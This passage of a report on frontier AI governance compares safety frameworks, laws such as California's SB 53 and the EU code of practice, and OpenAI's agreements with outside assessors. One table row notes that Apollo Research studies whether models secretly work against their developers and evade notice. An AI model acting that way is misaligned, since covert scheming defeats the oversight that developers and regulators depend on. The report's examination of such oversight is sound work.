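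Governance was also where developers could most easily have improved. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 75% for governance, but the median score was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

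Some of the documents have since changed or become outdated. Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework between April 2025 and September 2026, so the framework did not describe the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026, as Astra approached that level, the company announced that it would revise the framework.

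### Outside assessors with inside access

No reorganisation at a developer can change an outside assessor's boss. Altman's promise of employee-like access matched an earlier pledge by Anthropic. The newsletter thezvi sets out the terms on which OpenAI then admitted its four embedded assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
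| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of a model's behaviour after training | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run. The newsletter describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

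Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI controls some of the evidence behind them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not whether it was serious. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and applying cooling-off periods.

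The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside assessors negotiate small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after the public promise. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI tells critics no standards for such assessments exist yet.

The agreements have a more basic gap as protection against the four changes. According to the newsletter, none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors study models and tests, so they might find that tests had become worse after a reorganisation without learning that the reorganisation was the cause. Transluce hopes to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 examining how test results affect release decisions. That would come closest to showing whether executives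 still listen to the safety team, but it would miss any change made after the review ended.

### Laws and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for AI developers goes furthest on internal responsibility and resources. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to decide who checks whether their risk controls work, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that a company may choose internal auditors or outsiders to do the checking. Under the code, management should also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and should not retaliate against workers who report dangers to the authorities. A signatory that splits its safety team would therefore still have to specify who is responsible for what. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The code does not specify how much computing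 power is enough, or who may dismiss the head of safety.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance behind it and follow it. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law doesn't require an audit, but it protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, a group that would normally include a head of safety. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power over the matter, that its activities break the law or pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

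Of these rules, this one comes closest to protecting a safety head, but the protection depends on what she has reported. If she tells the president that her team needs its chips back, the law would probably not cover her, because that is an ordinary dispute over resources. A report of six failures in 50 attempts might not be covered either, unless she had good reason to think that a break-in could lead to a catastrophe. Conversations with researchers outside the company are also not protected.

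The duty to follow a published framework has a different weakness, because the developer writes the framework. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and may change it later. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards suffice. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, a future chief executive could take that job away from the group without risking a fine.

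New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also holds developers to their own published frameworks, but it lacks California's special protection for safety staff.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It includes two of the arrangements that most of the frameworks lacked. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it has had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitment to independent assessments when it announced the four agreements, ITPro reported. None of these commitments protects a safety head from dismissal.

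### Which changes each arrangement covers

| Arrangement | Head leaves | New executive above | Team moves | Team split | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dismissal for doing the job (GDPR) | Stops some dismissals | Bars instructions and penalties | Head keeps access to the top | No protection for other staff | The employer gives another reason |
| Board approval and disclosure (Basel) | Stops or exposes some dismissals | Board still reviews pay and budget | Needs approval if the head's post changes | Needs approval only if the head's post changes | Directors side with the chief executive |
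| Board committee that can halt releases (OpenAI) | Can still act on a finding | Can still act on a finding | Can still act on a finding | Can still act on a finding | The finding never reaches it |
| Responsible scaling officer (Anthropic) | Can speak for the team during a vacancy | Can defend its resources | Can defend its resources | Keeps one person responsible | The officer leaves or also wants the release |
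| Internal audit | Detects damage | Detects damage | Detects damage | Detects damage | The audit comes too late or managers capture it |
| Outside assessors (OpenAI) | May notice worse tests | May notice worse tests | May notice worse tests | May notice worse tests | The agreed scope leaves out the problem |
| EU code of practice | Duties need an owner | Requires enough resources | Requires enough resources | Duties need an owner | "Enough" has no agreed measure |
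| Protection for reporting danger (SB 53) | Stops some dismissals | Protects some warnings | Protects some warnings | Protects some warnings | The warning does not qualify |

None of these arrangements can keep a team head who wants to leave, but a board committee could interview every departing head within a week, without management present. Jan Leike and David Robinson both explained their concerns publicly after resigning, and directors should not have to learn of such concerns from the press. A departing head has less to fear from speaking frankly than one who stays, though someone who still owns shares in the company may hold back.

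These arrangements restrict team splits less than they restrict any other change. A developer could require its executives to give the board committee a list of the team's duties, with a named new owner for each, two weeks before any split or move. The executives could still reorganise for good reasons, and the committee would know whom to ask three months later whether the tests were still running.
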